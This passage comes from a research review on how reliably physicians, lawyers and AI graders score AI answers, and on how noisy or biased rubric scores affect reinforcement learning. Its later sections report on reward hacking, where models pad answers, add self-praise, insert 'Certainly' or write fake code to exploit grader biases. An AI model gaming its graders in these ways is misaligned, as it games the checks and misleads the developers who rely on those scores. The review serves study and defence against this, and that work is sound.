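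But someone would have to choose that wording, and the two psychiatrists would want different ones. The first thinks an explicit reminder is essential because an AI cannot know how isolated a user is or whom else the user might consult. Rewording the rubric would move their disagreement from scoring the responses to writing the rubric. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews support this for the boundaries criterion, but they took place after the ratings. Nobody rated a response twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement on the other criteria came from reviewers applying them inconsistently.

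### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

A much larger set of ratings comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a written criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in how strictly physicians judged explained 2.4 per cent of the variance in judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent. Neither explained the remaining 81.8 per cent.

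The residual includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the analysis has no separate term for the individual answer. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22 per cent of the time. Since 77 per cent of all judgements were "met", they would have disagreed about 35 per cent of the time by chance. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 62 per cent of the variance (0.22 / 0.354), which corresponds to a kappa of 0.38.

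Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a version that let each physician interpret each criterion in their own way, which halved the share due to criteria. Combining these results gives a rough breakdown.

| Source of variance | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Physicians disagree: general severity | 2% |
| Physicians disagree: personal reading of a criterion | 8% |
| Physicians disagree: the particular answer | 52% |
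| Physicians agree: some criteria are easier to meet | 8% |
| Physicians agree: some answers are better | 30% |

Severity was a minor problem here. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Clearer criteria might remove some of the 8 per cent that comes from personal readings. No physician judged the same case twice, so the 52 per cent cannot be separated into inconsistency and settled opinion. Inconsistency could be a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53 per cent of the time.

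They also tested whether physicians disagreed more when the medical question was uncertain. A separate group process had already labelled some of the users' questions as missing information or ambiguously phrased, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases of the first kind and 13.4 per cent of the second, compared with 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty. The lack of a settled answer alone barely changed how often they disagreed, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

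Missing details could divide physicians because each fills the gap differently, as reviewers do when the notes do not mention a mask. The criteria may also explain part of the difference, since physicians disagreed most on criteria about asking the user for more context (30.0 per cent) and least on those about expressing uncertainty (19.2 per cent). In any case, better questions would help only a little, because these labels explained about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

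## Agreement on rubric scores of AI answers

The HealthBench physicians marked AI answers against existing criteria. A rubric score also depends on which criteria the experts wrote and how much each counts. Two experts who disagree about both can still give an answer the same mark on every criterion.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Experts first write criteria for what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. A person or a model then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is usually the weighted points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Each PRBench criterion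 has a weight between −10, for an error that makes the whole answer invalid or harmful, and +10, for something essential to the answer.

Suppose the doctor on call had described the woman with COPD to an AI model at ten on the Sunday night and asked what to do. The model replied that her breathing was failing and that the doctor should continue the drugs and repeat the blood test within an hour. The lung specialist and the geriatrician then scored this answer on the same criteria, but each chose their own weights.

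| Criterion | Both physicians' mark | Specialist's weight | Geriatrician's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that her breathing is failing | Met | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends mask ventilation now | Not met | 10 | 2 |
| Recommends another blood test within an hour | Met | 3 | 8 |
| Asks what treatment the patient would want | Not met | 2 | 5 |
| Recommends high-dose oxygen, which could make her worse | Not met | −8 | −8 |
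| Score | | 8 / 20 = 40% | 13 / 20 = 65% |

The physicians agree on every mark, but their scores are 25 points apart. If each had also written the list alone and left out the item that mattered least to them, the scores would have been 44 and 72 per cent. A study that reported only their agreement on the marks would not show either difference.

### Agreement on criteria and weights

There is little evidence on whether experts agree about the criteria themselves. Akyürek and colleagues asked an independent expert to accept or reject each finished criterion, and the experts agreed with 93.9 per cent of them. With about 18 criteria per task, that leaves roughly one disputed criterion per task. Accepting someone else's list is also easier than independently writing the same one. In Greenfield and colleagues' study of urinary infections, the verdicts from two written standards for the same illness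 agreed with a kappa of only about 0.23.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading legal answers and describes a test in which three examiners scored essays for the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit but 0.36 for the panel as a whole. How criteria are weighted can matter just as much. In a Polish study, an AI grader given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three because each contained an error it considered fatal.

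Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether rubric totals are higher for better work. They had an AI model draft answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers either scored the drafts with expert-written rubrics or compared them in pairs. The average correlation between the intended quality order and the lawyers' combined ranking was 0.91 for the pairwise comparisons and 0.15 for the rubrics. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where the better draft won 67 per cent of direct comparisons and scored higher on the rubric 54 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half.

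About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria did not distinguish the drafts. However, the better drafts were also longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the better drafts' advantage in direct comparisons. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against these particular rubrics than for pairwise comparison.

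### Agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion

Most of the measurements concern the scoring of AI answers against rubrics. In HealthBench, 77 per cent of marks were "met", and the physicians' disagreements implied a kappa of about 0.38. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares physicians and a model grader on the same data using macro F1. The F1 for "met" combines two figures, the share of the first grader's "met" marks that the second also gave and the share of the second's that the first also gave. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If two graders mark the same share of criteria as met, random marking gives a macro F1 of 0.50, and kappa equals twice macro F1 minus one.

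Agreement was 0.672 between physicians and 0.698 between the model grader and individual physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report 0.709 for OpenAI's HealthBench grader, the older model GPT-4.1. The table shows the first two figures as approximate kappas, along with results from law and finance, including *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal tasks.

| Subject | Kappa between experts | Kappa between grader and experts | Source |
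|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (HealthBench) | about 0.34 | about 0.40 | *MeditronFO* |
| Law and finance | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61, depending on the grader | Akyürek and colleagues |
| US legal research | 0.64 | 0.71 to 0.73, against the majority of three lawyers | Nagl |
| Chinese law | Not reported | 0.59 | *LexRubric* |

Physicians may be no worse than lawyers at judging whether AI answers meet rubric criteria. Under the assumption in the University of York's model that physicians are equally accurate on every answer, their kappa of 0.38 would rise to about 0.56 if half the criteria were truly met. In the Chinese benchmark, raw agreement of 79 per cent and a kappa of 0.59 imply that the marks were split about evenly. Differences in how often the criteria were met could therefore explain most of the gap between the two kappas.

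The graders in US legal research were about as good as another lawyer. Their agreement figure is higher than the lawyers', but it comes from a comparison with a majority vote, which contains less random error than one lawyer's marks. If one lawyer's marks have a reliability of 0.64, a fourth lawyer would agree with the combined opinion of the other three at about 0.70.

Matching a single expert is also a low standard when experts agree so little. One physician's marks have a reliability of 0.34, so they correlate at only 0.58 with the average mark that all physicians would give. The model grader's calculated correlation with that average is about 0.68, which is higher than a typical physician's but far from perfect.

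Raw agreement can't be compared with these kappas. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a grader and trained annotators gave the same mark on 95 per cent of 3,864 items about patient records. That could mean the grading was excellent or that nearly every answer passed. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked labels on health questions and agreed on 92 to 95 per cent of them, but their kappas were between 0.00 and 0.18 because they accepted nearly every label.

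The kind of criterion affects agreement as much as the subject does. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' answers to economics tasks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 on a formal yes-or-no criterion, 0.30 on coherence and 0.17 on argumentation. It was 0.65 on the total score, which hides how little the raters agreed about the quality of the arguments.

### Agreement on overall quality

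Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experts to compare whole pieces of work instead of marking criteria. For 220 tasks from 44 occupations, experts in each task's occupation compared unlabelled work by an AI model and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A preference for the model scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human 0. Agreement was 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores.

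By this measure, agreement was 70.8 per cent between experts and 65.7 per cent between experts and OpenAI's model grader. If the experts had chosen at random, but given each verdict as often as they actually did, they would have agreed at least half the time. The 70.8 per cent therefore corresponds to a weighted kappa of at most 0.42, and less if one side usually won.

Medical ratings give a similar result. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites MedHELM, a test in which the ICC was 0.43 between clinicians and 0.47 between clinicians and a jury of model graders. Agreement on law exams is higher. Nagl reports that a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58 when 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Three reviewers reached 0.63 on German case solutions, a third of which were written by AI models. Exam answers probably vary more in quality, which gives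 graders larger differences to agree on.

The same reasoning suggests agreement will fall as AI models improve. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model graders judged three AI research systems on 931 criteria each. The graders' kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. Patwardhan and colleagues also found the most agreement on the least capable models. Figures from 2025 may therefore overstate agreement on the best models of late 2026.

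There is little evidence on whether reviewers agree when they score agents, AI systems that act over many steps. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives agents 100 tasks in electronic health records, such as following up an abnormal test result. Its scoring has 670 checkpoints, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). A program checks what the agent changed in the record, and a rubric covers the agent's reasoning and documentation. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, which tests whether the tasks are sound but not whether two physicians would give an agent the same score. *EvidenceAgentBench*, which scores agents that summarise medical research, still relied on one author's draft rubrics in November 2026. Physicians are due to grade 52 of the answers later.

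### Why consistent graders can be wrong

A model grader often gives almost the same marks when it is run again. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model graders mark HealthBench answers and ran each grader three times on part of the sample. Two runs of the same grader differed on 0 to 9 per cent of items, but Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was only 0.375. If two graders consistently give opposite marks on a yes-or-no criterion, one of them is consistently wrong. Averaging repeated runs of a grader reduces its random errors but does not correct its consistent ones.

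As with human reviewers, a vote among several AI graders does not remove mistakes that they share. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five graders had a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority vote. Han and Kim excluded ties, so the remaining cases were mostly ones where two physicians agreed. Based on HealthBench's overall rates of agreement, another physician would probably score about 0.75 on such cases. The graders ran at low reasoning settings, so the same models might do better at higher ones.

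Model graders share some errors because they have learned from similar material. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used an invented conversation and a criterion that the answer ask the user no follow-up questions. The answer they supplied consisted only of follow-up questions, but two graders from different companies marked the criterion as met. One of them had correctly explained why the answer failed. Patwardhan and colleagues' GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when it judged work from OpenAI's more capable models, and they point to evidence that models often favour their own responses. In the Thai study, examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores at or near those of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

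Clearer wording can make graders agree more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim had an AI model rewrite the criteria that split the graders most, without showing it any human marks. On a set of news summaries, alpha between the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. The rewriting seems to have led the graders to read the criteria the same way, though not necessarily as the experts did. Similarly, discussion brought pairs of physicians closer to each other but not to other pairs.

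### Language models and medical records

A hospital might want a model to judge patient care from the notes, as reviewers do. The nearest evidence is *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies in which language models graded the output of other AI systems. Only five of the studies dealt with clinical safety and quality. In the 10 studies whose kappas the review compares, agreement with human experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, but studies that found good agreement may have been more likely to report it.

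Agreement also depended on the reference. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but with the majority in 51 per cent. In another, kappa between a grader and human annotators on medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

Factual checks gave some of the better results. When graders compared AI-written accounts of hospital stays with the records, they agreed with experts on 89 per cent of 13,290 statements. They did worse when they had to interpret a patient's history. In studies of diagnostic coding, graders confused long-standing conditions with new ones and mishandled past illnesses, so they overrated the systems they were grading.

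Reviewing care would require even more interpretation. The graders in these studies scored answers written by AI systems, not clinicians' actions, so the results do not show how often a model would agree with physicians about the decision to wait on the Sunday night.

### When the answer key is wrong

The standard that graders apply can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and compared their numerical answers with experts' solutions. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent had been right in all these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

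Faulty answer keys are common in this field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 questions from an expert-written benchmark on which a model's answer had been rejected. It attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. It also found errors in 30 of 50 questions in a second benchmark. After corrections, the model's average score rose from 47 to 79 per cent on the first benchmark and from 61 to 87 per cent on the second. An audit of rejected answers will miss any question on which the model's answer matches an incorrect key.

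In physics, an expert can check a criterion by redoing the calculation, but there is no comparable check for a criterion such as "recommends mask ventilation now". If the lung specialist was wrong to include it, the graders will all agree that a better answer fails the criterion, and that answer will not receive the ten points.

### An estimated range

The table gives a range for the reliability of a single reviewer or model grader. The number of reviews is calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, assuming that errors are independent, although model graders' errors are often correlated.

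| What is judged | Estimated reliability | Reviews needed for 0.80 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1 or 2 | Measured on AI answers |
| Criteria that need expert judgement | 0.35 to 0.65 | 3 to 8 | Measured on AI answers |
| Overall quality of a decision | 0.20 to 0.45 | 5 to 16 | Upper end measured on AI work; lower end inferred from medicine |

The range for facts comes from two studies. In *RouterWorld* (2026), six annotators marked 150 answers, mostly to questions with a definite answer, and reached a kappa of 0.84. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a grader used during training agreed with human marks on 664 rubric items at 0.76. Agreement may fall below this range when reviewers have to find the facts in a long record, as it did for the chiropractors who audited patient files (0.59 on items classed as objective).

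Agreement between experts ranges from the level among physicians in HealthBench to the level among lawyers in US legal research. It can be much lower when the criteria are vague. The three psychiatrists who rated AI responses about mental health had ICCs of only 0.09 to 0.30.

The last range is the least certain. *GDPval* and MedHELM support its upper end, but they tested finished work and answers, not decisions with uncertain results. The lower end assumes that judging an AI agent's decision is like judging a doctor's. Single reviews of ordinary hospital care, and of whether a death was preventable, usually had a reliability of 0.1 to 0.3. An agent's log could make the task easier because it can record everything the agent saw and did, whereas the notes of the woman with COPD left out her refusal of the mask, but even with a complete log, reviewers would still have to judge whether it was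 right to wait.

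## What unreliable scores do to a model trained on them

Individual scores with a reliability of only 0.25 can still be used to train a better model, because training uses many thousands of them. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. Random grading errors push the model in different directions on different questions and largely cancel out. But if the grader consistently overrates a feature such as length, its errors all push the model in the same direction, and the model learns to produce that feature.

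### When the error rates are constant

Suppose a grader marks whether an answer meets one criterion. Let f be the rate of false passes, the share of answers failing the criterion that the grader passes anyway. Let m be the rate of false failures, the share of answers meeting it that the grader fails. If a certain way of answering truly meets the criterion with probability "truth", it earns the point either by meeting the criterion and getting a correct mark or by failing it and getting a false pass:

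expected score = truth × (1 − m) + (1 − truth) × f = f + (1 − f − m) × truth

Suppose the criterion "recommends mask ventilation now" has f = 0.20 and m = 0.10 for patients like the woman with COPD. One way of answering meets it 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Their expected scores are 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.62 and 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.48. The better way still has the higher expected score, as it would with any constant rates that add up to less than 1. But its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about twice as many scored answers.

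If f and m add up to 1, the score carries no information, and if they add up to more than 1, the worse answers score higher. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, in their mathematical model, constant error rates slow learning but leave the final accuracy unchanged as long as f + m is below 1. In practice, developers stop training when the budget runs out, so slower learning can still produce a worse model.

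### When the error rates depend on the answer

Now suppose the grader gives more false passes to long answers, because they often discuss mask ventilation somewhere without recommending it.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly meet the criterion | 60% | 50% |
| False passes (f) | 10% | 50% |
| False failures (m) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected score | 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.58 | 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.70 |
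| Marks that are wrong | 10% | 30% |

The model will learn to write long answers even though they are worse. Scoring more answers would not help, because the 0.12 difference in expected score is not due to chance. A confident tone or tidy formatting could have the same effect.

Checking the biased grader's accuracy before training might not reveal the problem. If nine in ten answers are short at first, it gets only 12 per cent of its marks wrong. That is fewer than the grader with constant error rates, which got 14 to 16 per cent wrong and still favoured the better answers. The biased grader's error rate rises towards 30 per cent as training makes long answers more common.

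### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Developers can also have a model write 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that true quality and grading error both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but part of that lead is luck. Since a score then has a correlation of √reliability with true quality, the expected gain is:

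gain in true quality = 1.77 × √reliability standard deviations

| Reliability of the scores | Expected gain | Same gain with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | Best of about 3 answers |
| 0.80 | 1.58 | Best of about 11 answers |
| 1.00 | 1.77 | Best of 16 answers |

Scores with a reliability of 0.25 therefore still give half of the possible gain. Averaging 12 independent scores for each answer would raise reliability to 0.80, but would require 192 scores instead of 16. Getting the same gain with one score per answer would require about 750 answers, so in this case scoring the same answers again takes much less work than generating more.

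The winning answer's score overstates its quality. At a reliability of 0.25, about three quarters of its lead over the average answer is grading error.

### Why medical reliability is not a limit on training

Researchers usually found a reliability of 0.1 to 0.3 for single medical reviews, measured by comparing different patients. Training instead compares answers to the same question. If one grader scores the whole group, its general severity affects every answer equally and so doesn't change the comparison. The answers may also differ in quality more than the patients' care did. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.25, if severity no longer counted, the residual stayed at 60 points of variance and real differences rose from 25 points to 60, reliability would be 60 / 120 = 0.50. It would fall again if training made the answers more alike.

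Training also combines scores from many questions. A habit such as asking what treatment the patient wants can appear in thousands of answers, and the average score of those answers can show whether the habit helps, even if no single score is reliable. Hospital averages become reliable in the same way.

But the medical figures can also overstate how reliable the scores are. Reviewers may agree partly because they share a bias, such as being influenced by knowing that the patient died. Unlike the doctors under review, a model in training spends thousands of rounds learning what its reviewers reward, so it would learn to exploit that bias.

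### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, showed that rubric scores from a cheap grader can improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HealthBench questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The trained model scored 23.9 per cent on held-out HealthBench questions when the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It scored 34.8 per cent when the grader also had physicians' rubrics, and 35.9 per cent with rubrics an AI model had written from reference answers. When the AI model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0 per cent.

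GPT-4o-mini also marked the paper's HealthBench evaluations, so part of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly. That cannot explain why a model trained with science rubrics did up to 7 per cent better on multiple-choice questions than one trained on ratings without a rubric.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* followed a similar model through longer training. Compared with the majority view of three stronger models, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed 10.3 per cent of all medical criteria and wrongly failed 6.8 per cent. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model being trained had just begun to pass. All three stronger models rejected 39 per cent of these new passes at first and 65 per cent by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

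The better grader solved only part of the problem. When the three stronger models judged answers with the rubric, they preferred the model trained by the better grader on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9 per cent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Training can make answers worse in this way even if f and m are both zero, because "truth" in the formula means only that the answer meets the criterion, and a bad answer can meet most of the criteria in a poor rubric.

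*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultation. Two judges compared the models' answers without seeing the rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of comparisons, and the other did in nearly all. But both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so rubric training does not always make answers worse.

### Adding a known bias

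To know exactly what the grader was overrating, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the rubric score for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing or certain words. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to find a feature sooner if good answers already contained it more often than bad ones. Normal training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

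*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on arithmetic problems, where a program can check every answer. The table shows how often two models answered correctly after training.

| How the grader marked answers | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passed half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
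| Failed half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passed any answer within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passed any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passed any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models put the word before their usual working, so they still got many sums right. With "python", they wrote imitation code and made up its output. The damage depended on how common the feature was before training and whether it usually appeared in correct answers.

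Graders that made fewer errors sometimes did more damage. Egashira and colleagues also had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. The grader passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the model ended up worse, apparently because it learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Some systematic errors did little harm. When the grader passed wrong answers of a certain length, the models mostly failed to exploit this and learned more slowly. When it failed every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

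### How much random error a model can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. With correct results, the model scored 0.890 on new problems. When all the results for a question were reversed 20 per cent of the time, the score fell by less than one percentage point, though the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points. The score fell by about two points when the reversal rate was 30 per cent, and substantially when it was 40 per cent or higher.

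The grouping of the errors mattered. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, reversing marks separately for each answer or each test lowered the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86, whereas reversing them for the whole group lowered it by about 0.01. The expected score after reversal is the same in every case, p + (1 − 2p) × the true score, where p is the noise rate. But training divides the scores by their spread within the group, so error patterns with the same average can have different effects. When an AI grader replaced the tests, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in a single run of each.

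*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It replaced correct maths answers in the answer key with wrong ones written by AI models, after checking that they were wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. They think the two papers disagree because they studied different errors. Unlike random reversals, which reward no particular mistake, these answer keys rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

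The effect of wrong marks also depends on the model. With the marks for 40 per cent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 per cent on a maths test, compared with 76 per cent when trained on correct marks, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models improved on new problems even when nearly all the answer keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems.

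Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. A possible but disputed explanation is that the model had seen the test questions in earlier training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 7B, taken from different stages of its original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version improved more on average. A Qwen model doing well despite noisy scores is therefore weak evidence that the noise is harmless, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

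### Using several graders

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same medical rubrics but different graders. When trained with a single grader, the model scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, depending on the grader. When trained on the averaged scores of the weakest of these graders and one of the best, it scored only 0.307, which did not beat training with the better grader alone.

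Averaging graders' scores also does not stop a model from exploiting errors the graders share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average judgement of four AI evaluators at first improved at maths. With further training, the average reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

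### Dropping disputed items

When Liu and colleagues left out the roughly 5 per cent of answers on which the two graders strongly disagreed, the score rose from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the score for the best single grader.

*RAR^2* (2026) drops unreliable criteria instead of answers. The grader marks each answer several times, and the method uses the Spearman–Brown calculation to estimate, for each criterion, how much of the variation in the average marks comes from real differences between answers. A criterion does not count towards the reward if that share is unlikely to be at least half. Averaging the repeated marks but keeping every criterion gave HealthBench scores of 46.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 69.7 for a 30-billion one. Dropping the unreliable criteria raised these to 49.7 and 74.3.

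This is good evidence for removing random error, but a criterion that the grader consistently misreads would stay in the reward. Dropping criteria that experts dispute could leave the main decision unscored. Here it would remove "recommends mask ventilation now", the criterion for that decision, because the lung specialist and the geriatrician disagree about it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed criteria at random at each training step so that the model could not rely on a trick that satisfied only one of them. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked its progress with a stronger grader. When all the criteria were kept, the model's score from the stronger grader on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2 per cent and later averaged 28.2. When about half were removed at each step, it peaked at 31.5 and later averaged 30.1. In science,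 scores late in training averaged 50.4 per cent with all the criteria and 57.4 with some removed, but both runs had peaked above 67. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than removing criteria, provided the developer had a stronger grader to check with.

### Weighting by agreement

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to human raters who contradict themselves. That should reduce random error, but it would give full weight to a rater who is consistently wrong. The same problem arises with AI graders. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one grader's repeated marks agreed about 95 per cent of the time, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.88, so weighting by consistency would have corrected little. In *RAR^2*, the grader's marks became more stable when it always chose its most likely output, but its agreement with experts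 fell by more than 15 per cent.

Liu and colleagues instead gave more weight to whichever grader was more confident about an answer. On its own, this did slightly worse than the better grader alone (0.330). Combined with dropping disputed answers, it produced their best result, 0.364. However, one of the two graders in that combination, GPT-4o-mini, also marked the test.

### Correcting a known bias

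A developer who knows which feature the grader overrates can penalise it in the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini alone, its answers grew to an average of 3,869 characters. A length penalty cut the average to 1,815 and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314. However, the test cut off very long answers, which would have favoured shorter ones.

A small amount of trustworthy marking can also help. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader for one training step in ten, which largely repaired the damage from "Certainly" and from near misses. With "python", they had to use it every second step. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean human preferences to correct noisy ones. In its tests, two earlier correction methods raised a safety score from 0.665 to 0.705 and 0.727, and the new method scored higher than both. Medicine has no perfect grader, so a panel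 of experts would have to supply the clean marks.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models. Most of the models were small, rarely above 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well these defences would work on the largest models.

### Training on the spread of expert views

Another proposal is to keep all the experts' ratings instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people disagree for good reasons, a model should learn the full spread of their labels. A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trained one to predict a range of ratings. Its predictions split into separate clusters more often when human raters disagreed more. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with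 Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses repeated human judgements, and predicts both an average and a spread. Capturing disagreement may not require special training. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate cyberbullying, favours training on majority labels and adjusting the model's predictions afterwards.

These studies show that a model can learn to predict disagreement. They don't establish whether a second model trained on those predictions would give better answers, because the reward still has to be a single number. Suppose every physician rates one answer about the woman with COPD at 6 out of 10, while half rate another answer at 10 and half at 3. If the reward is the average rating, the disputed answer scores higher, 6.5 to 6. If the reward subtracts half of the standard deviation of the ratings, the disputed answer falls to 4.75 and the other answer scores higher.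 Someone has to decide how cautious the model should be when experts disagree, because the ratings don't settle that.
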